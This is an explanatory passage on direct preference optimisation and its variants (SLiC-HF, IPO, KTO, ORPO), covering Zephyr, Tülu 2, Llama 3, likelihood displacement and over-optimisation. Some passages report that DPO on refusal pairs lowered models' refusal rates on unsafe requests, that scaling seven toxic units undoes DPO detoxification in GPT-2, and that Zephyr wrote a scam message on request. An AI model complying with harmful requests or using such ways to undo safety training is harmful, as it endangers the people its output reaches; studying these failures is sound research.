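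This experiment is weak evidence about PPO. The researchers took a publicly available model that others had trained with PPO on the same data, but couldn't find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B. They instead compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling, a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better. Later researchers tuned PPO more carefully and got better results from it than from DPO.

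### Two earlier methods without a reinforcement learning loop

DPO was not the first way to train on preferences without PPO. *RRHF* (2023) had appeared in April, and Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, published their method in May, shortly before DPO. RRHF still needed a reward model, whereas Zhao and colleagues, who worked at Google, trained on human preferences directly. Their loss, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes, can be written for one preference pair as

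$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}}\mid x)$$

Here δ is the required margin and λ is the weight on imitating a target response, which keeps the policy close to the SFT model.

Zhao and colleagues had already reported several of the advantages that later made DPO popular. In their tests on Reddit summaries, SLiC-HF clearly improved on SFT and was competitive with an earlier PPO implementation, while being simpler, easier to tune and needing less compute. It could also learn from human feedback on a different model's responses. DPO was therefore arguably not the first practical alternative to PPO.

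DPO added a reference model and a β that come from RLHF's objective, whereas SLiC-HF's δ and λ have no counterpart in that objective. The reference model matters when the two responses differ in length. If the chosen response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and the model gives every token a probability of one half, their log-probabilities are −139 and −69. SLiC-HF's ranking term then starts with a penalty of about 70 plus δ, only because the chosen response is longer. DPO's margin for this pair starts at zero, because DPO measures only changes from the reference model.

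SLiC-HF didn't catch on, which Lambert attributes to a mixture of luck and effectiveness. DPO also took time to catch on. He recalls that researchers took until about the autumn of 2023 to find the right data and settings, in particular "surprisingly low learning rates".

### Zephyr and the UltraFeedback data

Zephyr-7B, which a team at Hugging Face released in October 2023, changed this. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team trained it without new human labels. They started from Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations kept from UltraChat, a dataset of 1.47 million generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model trained on the full dataset had made capitalisation errors and opened answers with "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car.

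The preference pairs came from *UltraFeedback* (2023), a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from various language models. GPT-4 had rated the responses for qualities such as honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. Tunstall and colleagues marked the response with the highest average rating as chosen and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. Random selection gave more varied pairs than always using the worst response, and made the task harder.

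GPT-4's ratings were a reasonable substitute for human ones. A reward model trained only on *UltraFeedback* predicted human preferences more accurately than earlier open reward models, by an average of more than 6 percentage points.

Tunstall and colleagues kept β at 0.1 but lowered the peak learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to $5\times10^{-7}$. This was half the value in the DPO paper and one fortieth of what they had used for SFT. Their training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

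They evaluated the model on two benchmarks with GPT-4 as the judge. MT-Bench rates answers to questions and follow-up questions from 1 to 10, while AlpacaEval measures how often a model's answer beats that of an older OpenAI model. They also trained versions of the model that left out or replaced parts of the procedure:

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of DPO, no SFT | 4.76 | 30.76% |
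| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| SFT, then imitation of the best UltraFeedback responses | 6.19 | 78.54% |
| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |
| Zephyr-7B: SFT, then three passes of DPO | 7.34 | 90.60% |

DPO did not work without SFT. The model never properly learned the format of a conversation and filled its answers with the markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next. The third and fourth rows show that imitating the best responses made the model worse, but training it to prefer them to rejected responses improved its MT-Bench score. Tunstall and colleagues described the gain from one pass of DPO as large on both benchmarks, but the AlpacaEval gain of 0.42 points is well within the error they reported.

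Zephyr's final MT-Bench score was higher than the 6.86 of Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback. Llama 2 Chat 70B was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval, with 92.66%. Zephyr also beat Xwin-LM 7B, one of the few open models trained with PPO, but Xwin-LM didn't start from Mistral, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DPO.

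Zephyr's scores may be inflated because GPT-4 labelled its training data and then judged its results. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 tends to favour long answers and models that have learned from it. Zephyr was also much weaker than proprietary models in mathematics and coding. The team had trained it to be helpful without considering safety, and when they asked it for a scam text message, it wrote one and added a disclaimer.

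### Tülu 2 and the step to 70 billion parameters

The DPO paper had left open whether the method would work on much larger models. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, tested this a month after Zephyr. Working mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, they fine-tuned Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 326,154 examples and then applied DPO with UltraFeedback. They reused Zephyr's settings and were surprised that these worked at all three sizes. The scores of the 70-billion-parameter model changed as follows:

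| Test | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (open-ended questions) | 86.6% | 95.1% |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 7.49 | 7.89 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.3 | 67.8 |
| Codex-Eval (programming) | 68.5 | 68.9 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 68.4 | 66.0 |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 53.6 | 35.8 |

DPO made the model better at the kind of answer that GPT-4 had rated in the training data, but barely changed its knowledge and programming scores. The large drop in the multilingual test score probably came from the data, which was mostly in English. Answers to AlpacaEval questions also became about 40% longer, so part of the improvement there may reflect GPT-4's tendency to rate longer answers higher.

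Ivison and colleagues also found that UltraFeedback contained prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, so Zephyr's score on that test is unreliable. When they gave Zephyr prompts designed to produce hateful text, 64% of its responses were toxic, compared with 0.5% for their own 7-billion-parameter DPO model. Both models were trained on UltraFeedback with the same DPO settings, so the difference must come from something else, such as the starting model or the SFT data.

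The Tülu 2 team chose DPO because it was simple to implement, and they left a large-scale comparison with PPO to future work. Their results therefore showed that DPO was stable at 70 billion parameters, but not that it was better than PPO.

### Meta's changes for Llama 3

Meta used DPO in 2024 for Llama 3, a family of open models with up to 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company trained in several rounds, each with SFT followed by DPO. It mostly used the latest preference pairs, which came from the best models of the previous rounds. This kept the data close to what the current model would write, although DPO still trained on a fixed set of pairs in each round. Meta also used a separate reward model to select good responses for SFT.

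Meta changed DPO's loss in two ways. It excluded formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a response. These tokens occur in both the chosen and the rejected response, so the original loss tries to raise their probability in one and lower it in the other. Meta suspected that this was why some models repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. It also added an SFT term on the chosen responses with a weight of 0.2, much like the second term in SLiC-HF. This helped preserve the format of the answers and keep the probability of the chosen responses from falling, as it can with the original loss.

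Meta had tried PPO as well. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, reports that the company found DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better. This was a significant endorsement because Meta had the resources to run PPO. But the result reflects one company's experience with its own data and software, so it doesn't show that a well-tuned PPO would perform worse elsewhere.

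### Why DPO seemed like a breakthrough

When the DPO paper came out, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open software, and Lambert recalls that most open models described as "aligned" had only been through SFT. DPO let those groups add preference training with a loss function that takes a few lines of code, and the model didn't have to generate text during training. Zephyr's runs took two to four hours on 16 GPUs, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours, while the reinforcement learning for Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter summariser had taken about 7,700. Zephyr's team had newer hardware and a different task, and their figure doesn't include the creation of UltraFeedback, but a university group could still repeat the experiment several times.

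DPO's stability mattered as well as its cost. Settings that worked for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model also worked for a Llama model ten times as large, so a new project didn't need a long search for settings. UltraFeedback then removed the need to pay for human labels. Most groups still couldn't train the largest models, since the DPO stage for the largest Tülu 2 model took about a week on 512 TPU cores. But at 7 billion parameters, researchers could change the data or the loss and see the result the same day. Lambert considers this lower barrier to experimentation the most important effect of DPO and related methods.

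In his talk *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) estimates that DPO achieves "~80% or more of the final performance" at far lower cost. This is a rough estimate from someone who worked on both Zephyr and Tülu 2, and he doesn't specify how to measure the percentage. In his account, DPO dominated open models in 2024, before attention moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in 2025 and to training agents in 2026. The checkpoints of *Tulu 3* (2024) already reflect this change, with DPO as the middle stage between SFT and reinforcement learning.

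In his course, Lambert calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". He thinks most leading laboratories now have enough engineers to use methods that are harder to run but reach higher peak performance. He also argues that the choice between DPO and its variants matters far less than the starting model and the data.

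## Why DPO can make the preferred answer less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the two implicit rewards. If β = 0.1 and training raises the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected one's by 3, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. If training instead lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 3 and the rejected one's by 8, the margin is 0.1 × (−3 + 8) = 0.5, so the loss is the same. But the chosen response becomes about seven times as likely as under the reference model in the first case, and about one twentieth as likely in the second.

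Several groups reported in 2024 that DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this "likelihood displacement" and investigated where the lost probability goes. Probabilities must sum to 1, so other responses gain whatever these two lose. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those other responses are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

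Lowering the rejected response's probability is often the easier way to increase the margin, because the loss uses the logarithms of the probabilities. Cutting a response's probability from 2% to 1% changes the margin as much as raising another's from 50% to 100%. The logarithm of the rejected response's probability can also fall without limit, whereas the preferred response's probability can't rise above 100%. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the rejected response can therefore dominate training even when both probabilities move in the intended directions.

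### How the chosen response gets dragged down

Every DPO step includes a push to raise the chosen response's log-probability. It can still fall, because both responses depend on the same parameters and the push against the rejected response affects the chosen one too. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step of size η moves the parameters by $\eta(g_w - g_l)$, which changes the log-probabilities by approximately

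$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) = \eta\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) = \eta\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

A DPO gradient step moves the parameters by $\eta(g_w - g_l)$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. To first order, this changes the margin between the two log-probabilities by $\eta\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. For example, if $g_w = (1, 0)$, $g_l = (1.5, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the chosen log-probability falls by 0.05 and the rejected one by 0.175, so the margin grows by 0.125.

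Razin and colleagues derived a similar condition from the model's hidden embeddings. A hidden embedding is the vector of numbers that a language model computes from the text so far, and that its last layer converts into probabilities for the next token. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

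$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger drop in the probability of the chosen response. The derivation assumes that training can adjust every hidden embedding directly, and it replaces a set of varying coefficients with 1. Because of these simplifications, the score needed testing on real models.

For each model and dataset, the researchers ranked the pairs by CHES score and trained on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the order of the scores matched the severity of displacement exactly. Training on the highest-scoring pairs made the chosen responses much less likely, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs made them more likely. The number of edits between the responses did not predict displacement in this test, contrary to an earlier explanation that attributed it to pairs differing in only a few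 words. Two responses can share few words and still be similar in the model's internal representation.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Displacement does not require a large dataset or long responses. Razin and colleagues gave models a statement and asked whether they agreed, with a single token as the answer. After a round of SFT, they applied DPO to one prompt and one pair of tokens. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

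| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, and "Yes" after a space |

The fall in the last row is the largest, but it is harmless because the probability went to other ways of writing the same answer. In the other rows, some of the lost probability went to answers with a different or opposite meaning.

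A made-up example shows how DPO can make the preferred answer less likely. The last layer of a language model stores a vector for each token, and a token's probability rises with the inner product between its vector and the hidden embedding. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. If the vectors are (−2, 1) for "No" and (−3, −1) for "Never", that direction is (1, 2).

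| Token | Vector | Inner product with (1, 2) | Probability before | Probability after a step of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 1) | 0 | 0.850 | 0.534 |
| Never | (−3, −1) | −5 | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| Yes | (2, 1) | 4 | 0.100 | 0.464 |

The first coordinate represents agreement. "No" and "Never" are both negative there, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they have in common. The remaining direction favours "Yes", even though neither the chosen nor the rejected answer expresses agreement. The loss still falls because "No" now leads "Never" by much more.

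### A refusal dataset that made models less safe

The same thing can happen in safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse harmful requests more often, though both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model identified refusals, which the researchers marked as preferable to compliance. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model picked the better one.

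After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on new prompts. Nothing in the training data rewarded helpfulness, so the drop was not a trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. DPO trained the models to prefer one refusal to another, much as it had trained them to prefer "No" to "Never" in the earlier experiment, and probability moved to compliant answers. Training separately on pairs of two compliant answers also reduced the refusal rate.

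Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores reversed the result, and the models refused more often than before. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly, but refusal rates fell again with larger shares. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of models caused no displacement. Correctly labelled data can therefore still train a model to behave wrongly if the two responses in each pair are too similar.

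### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives another explanation, based on how likely the rejected response is before training. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token and converts the logits into probabilities. A gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability reduces that token's logit and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest increase.

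Suppose the next token has four options. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1 against the least likely token, D, and of the same step against the most likely one, A:

| Token | Before | After a step against D | After a step against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95.7% | 88.6% |
| B | 6% | 2.8% | 6.9% |
| C | 3% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down D more than halves the probabilities of B and C, and A gains everything the others lose. Ren and Sutherland call this concentration of probability on the most likely token the squeezing effect. Pushing down A instead spreads probability to all the other tokens. DPO also pushes up the chosen response, which counteracts squeezing. But the two responses soon diverge, and DPO keeps pushing down the rejected response's tokens in contexts that never occur in the chosen one.

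DPO is prone to making the preferred response less likely when another model or a person wrote the responses, because the policy may assign both a low probability. DPO's weighting does not prevent this, because every pair starts with the same weight, however unlikely the rejected response already is.

To test the theory, Ren and Sutherland trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset or UltraFeedback. They tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of them and unrelated text. Nearly all of these fell during DPO. They also measured the total log-probability of the most likely token at each position, given the preceding part of the chosen response. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The policy was assigning more probability to whatever was already most likely,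 which could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

Their remedy was to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely at first, so lowering their probability during DPO causes less squeezing. Before DPO, the resulting model won only 47% of comparisons with a model given ordinary SFT, as judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO on both models, it won 69% as judged by ChatGPT and 60% as judged by Claude 3. Both win rates were lower after six passes.

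Later papers support this account but disagree about how fundamental the problem is. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and proposes an optimisation method to counteract it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to rejected responses that are too easy to recognise as bad. On this view, preference training itself is sound, and the problem comes from not limiting the gradient from those responses.

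Using responses from the policy itself should reduce squeezing, because they are more likely under the policy than responses from other sources. Displacement can still happen, however. It did in the refusal experiment, where the models had written their own responses, because the two responses in each pair were too similar.

### Keeping the chosen response likely

Changing the loss is another way to deal with displacement. Pal and colleagues proposed one such change, DPO-Positive, in their early 2024 paper *Smaug*. Razin and colleagues group it with methods that add a term to keep the chosen response likely, as Meta did for Llama 3, and their theory supports adding one. In the example at the start of this section, such a term would make the loss lower when the chosen response rises by 2 than when it falls by 3.

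This doesn't necessarily protect the model's other abilities. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with an SFT term and a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities per token. The chosen responses stayed about as likely as before, and over 96% of the margin came from making the rejected ones less likely. On tasks based on financial filings, accuracy fell by 0.55 percentage points for extracting details, 3.5 for writing structured tool calls and 30 for sorting queries into five categories.

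The preference data contained no examples of the sorting task and mostly rewarded long analytical answers, whereas sorting required a short label. But the data contained no examples of extraction either, and the model kept that ability. Yuan did not train a version without the SFT term, so the term may have prevented even greater damage.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the KL penalty. For each response, let $t$ be its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of $t\log t$ over the reference model's responses. The term $t\log t$ is zero at $t = 1$ but reaches a minimum of about −0.37 at $t = 1/e \approx 0.37$. The term for a response that loses 63% of its probability therefore reduces the penalty, although in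 the full divergence the terms for responses that gain probability more than offset this reduction.

Pipano and colleagues proved that DPO's loss also follows from an objective that applies the penalty only to responses in the dataset. Nothing in that objective offsets the reduction. If at least one response outside the dataset has a reward as high as any in it, the best policy gives every response in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability. This condition is easy to meet when the dataset has only two responses per prompt.

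SquaredPO replaces $t\log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$, which has its minimum at $t = 1$. The resulting loss resembles DPO's with a separate β for each response, equal to the original β divided by $t$. If a response falls to one twentieth of its reference probability, its β becomes 20 times as large. In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SquaredPO reduced displacement but performed about as well as DPO, which also suggests that displacement often does little harm.

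### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a study led by Rafailov, found much the same rise and fall in quality as in RLHF. The researchers trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tested DPO and two other direct alignment methods, SLiC and IPO, at seven values of β each. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

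Win rates rose and then declined as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. With weak penalties, models performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest was more robust, and IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence did about as well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for that particular formula.

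In DPO training, the win rate was not strongly related to the loss or to how often the implicit reward ranked the chosen response above the rejected one. Someone who watches only the loss may therefore keep training after the answers have begun to get worse. To notice the decline, they need to generate new answers and judge them.

The researchers attribute this to the loss, which many different policies can minimise, including some that favour responses nobody has judged. The earlier example, with comparisons between only two of three answers, had the same problem. In a toy experiment with one preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all made both sequences in the pair less likely and moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

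### When a fall is harmless

The same study also argues that some displacement is necessary when SFT has already trained the reference model on the chosen responses, because these then resemble the reference model's own output. The average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over that output is minus a KL divergence, so any policy that differs from the reference model must give such responses a lower average log-probability than the reference model does. In the experiments, win rates improved as the log-probability of the chosen responses began to fall, and got worse only after it had fallen further.

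Lowering the probability of rejected responses may also have a benefit. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated DPO's gradient into the part that raises chosen responses and the part that lowers rejected ones. The lowering part helped move the model towards its final answers on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, later in training, but had no clear role on familiar kinds. This may help explain why DPO generalises better than SFT.

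Displacement probably matters less when a prompt has many good answers. A request for advice has many, so a model can lose one wording and use another. A mathematics problem has only a few correct responses, so lost probability can easily go to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this argument and cites four earlier papers that found DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Zephyr and Tülu 2 improved at conversation after DPO, and Razin and colleagues take such successes as a sign that displacement is often benign in general instruction following.

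### What DPO changed inside GPT-2

Making a response unlikely does not remove the model's ability to produce it. Lee, Bai and colleagues studied this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They trained it with DPO to prefer ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences to toxic ones, then tested it on 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit extremely toxic text. An automated toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while the model's ability to predict ordinary text declined only slightly.

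Before applying DPO, Lee and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that produce toxic words. A layer contains thousands of units, each with a key vector and a value vector. When the model's internal state matches a unit's key, the unit adds its value vector to that state, which makes certain words more likely. The researchers found units whose value vectors promoted insults and swear words. Subtracting one of these vectors from the model's final internal state reduced toxicity, which confirmed that these vectors contributed to it.

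DPO barely changed these vectors or any other parameters, but its many tiny changes across the layers shifted the model's internal state away from the keys, so the toxic units became less active. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty makes the changes so small and widespread, but they didn't test this.

Multiplying the key vectors of just seven toxic units by ten made those units easier to activate and undid the training. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original value, and the model still predicted ordinary text as well as it had after DPO.

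## Four changed loss functions: IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO

DPO's loss takes only a few lines of code, so it was easy to change. In May 2024, *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) listed nine losses for training on preferences without reinforcement learning, including its own. Four of them became widely known. IPO limits how far training separates the two responses in a pair, KTO learns from single responses, ORPO merges preference training with SFT, and SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token.

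### IPO: a finite target for the margin

Suppose everyone prefers answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 100% preference requires an infinite difference in reward, so DPO's loss keeps falling as that difference grows. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the optimal policy then gives B a probability of zero whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty has no effect.

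This can happen even when preferences aren't unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A but only one person compared the two answers, that person probably chose A, so A has a 100% preference rate in the data. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one label each. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less vulnerable because its reward model usually underfits such data and gives finite rewards. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection.

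They traced the problem to the quantity that RLHF and DPO maximise, which is in effect the log-odds of being preferred. Raising a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) maximises the probability itself:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

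Here $y$ is a response from the policy, $y'$ is one from the model that generated the data, $p^*$ is the share of people who prefer $y$, and τ has the same role as β. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the KL penalty always matters. A rearrangement like the one behind DPO turns this objective into a loss on preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_\theta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right], \qquad h_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

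The gap $h_\theta$ is DPO's margin before multiplication by β. With τ = 0.1, the target is a gap of 5. Gaps of 3 and 7 both give a loss of 4, and training moves both towards 5.

If the reference model gives A and B 50% each and everyone prefers A, the best policy under IPO gives A 51% with τ = 10, 62% with τ = 1 and 99% with τ = 0.1. The best policy under DPO gives A 100% in every case.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this only on toy problems with three or four possible actions. In one, the data had one comparison for each pair of three actions, and all the comparisons were consistent with one ranking. DPO moved all the probability to the top action at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large. This confirms the theory but is weak evidence about language models, where training normally stops long before the margin becomes extreme.

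IPO takes about as much compute as DPO because it uses the same log-probabilities. Its main drawback is that every pair with a single label has the same target, no matter how much better the chosen response is. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so it doesn't prevent likelihood displacement.

### KTO: learning from a thumbs up or down

Chatbot users rarely compare two answers, but they may mark a single answer as good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *KTO* that such feedback is cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant than preference pairs. DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, so it can't use this feedback directly.

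KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory describes how people value uncertain outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, each further dollar matters less than the one before, and losses weigh more than equal gains. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 experiments with monetary gambles, the median participant weighted a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain.

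Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the curve that Kahneman and Tversky had fitted with the logistic function σ, which has a similar shape but is numerically more stable. The value of a response is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

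and the loss is $\mathbb{E}[\lambda_y - v(x,y)]$, where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for good responses and $\lambda_U$ for bad ones. These two weights set how much good and bad examples count. The term $r_\theta$ is the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and β controls how quickly the value levels off. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model.

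If training makes all kinds of text more probable relative to the reference model, $z_0$ rises too and the loss barely improves. To reduce the loss, training has to raise the probability of good responses in particular. Computing $z_0$ exactly would require new samples from the policy, so KTO estimates it by matching each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt. It averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero.

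KTO also gives very difficult examples less weight than DPO does. If β = 0.1 and a good response's log-ratio is 50 below $z_0$, the slope of the logistic function is 0.007, compared with 0.25 at the reference point, so the example has almost no effect on training. In DPO, a pair whose margin is equally wrong has a weight of 0.993, close to the maximum. KTO's low weighting helps if the example is mislabelled, but it can also make training ignore difficult examples that are correctly labelled.

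Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama models of about 1 to 30 billion parameters on three preference datasets. For KTO, they split each pair into one good and one bad example. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the responses used as SFT targets. After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO did significantly better than DPO on Llama models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models.

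They also trained the SFT version of Zephyr on UltraFeedback for one pass, with these results:

| Test | SFT only | DPO | KTO | KTO, one response per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| Reasoning (BBH) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |

The last column is the best evidence that KTO doesn't need pairs, because the model was trained on only one response to each prompt and half as much data. In another test, the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good examples for Llama-7B, and KTO still outperformed DPO. They compensated by raising $\lambda_D$ to 13.33, which gave the remaining good examples slightly more total weight than the bad ones.

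The 13.5-point lead in mathematics depends partly on the shape of the value function. When the researchers replaced it with log σ, the function in DPO's loss, the score fell from 53.5 to 42.5. The lead doesn't extend to every kind of task. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, Meng and colleagues found that KTO scored about two points lower than DPO on both Mistral models.

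KTO needs a reference model and an extra pass through the network to estimate $z_0$. It also needs different settings from DPO, and its best learning rate is usually two to ten times as high.

### ORPO: imitation and preference in one stage

DPO normally follows SFT, which can make rejected responses more likely as well as chosen ones. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) showed this with a 350-million-parameter model trained only on the chosen responses from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. The probability of the rejected responses rose at a similar rate to that of the chosen ones. Both kinds of response are assistant dialogue, and nothing in the SFT loss penalises the worse one.

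Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds such a penalty to SFT, which removes the need for a second stage. Let $P_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's $|y|$ tokens. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma(\log o_w - \log o_l)\big], \qquad o = \frac{P_\theta}{1-P_\theta}$$

Here $o_w$ and $o_l$ are the odds of the chosen and the rejected response. The first term trains the model to imitate the chosen response. The second, weighted by λ, trains it to prefer that response to the rejected one. If the mean token probability is 0.4 for the chosen response and 0.3 for the rejected one, their odds are 0.67 and 0.43. The odds ratio is 1.56, and the second term is 0.50 before multiplication by λ.

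Hong and colleagues chose odds because they vary more than probabilities, so a moderate difference between the responses is enough to reduce the loss. They argue that a ratio of probabilities would lower the probability of rejected responses too much while the model is still learning what an answer should look like.

Mistral 7B trained with ORPO on UltraFeedback alone, with λ = 0.1, won 11.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and a version trained on cleaned data won 12.2%. Zephyr, trained in separate SFT and DPO stages, won 11.0%. A more direct comparison with DPO used smaller models and a reward model as the judge. On the helpful-and-harmless data, ORPO won 42% of comparisons against DPO at 125 million parameters, 49% at 350 million and 71% at 1.3 billion.

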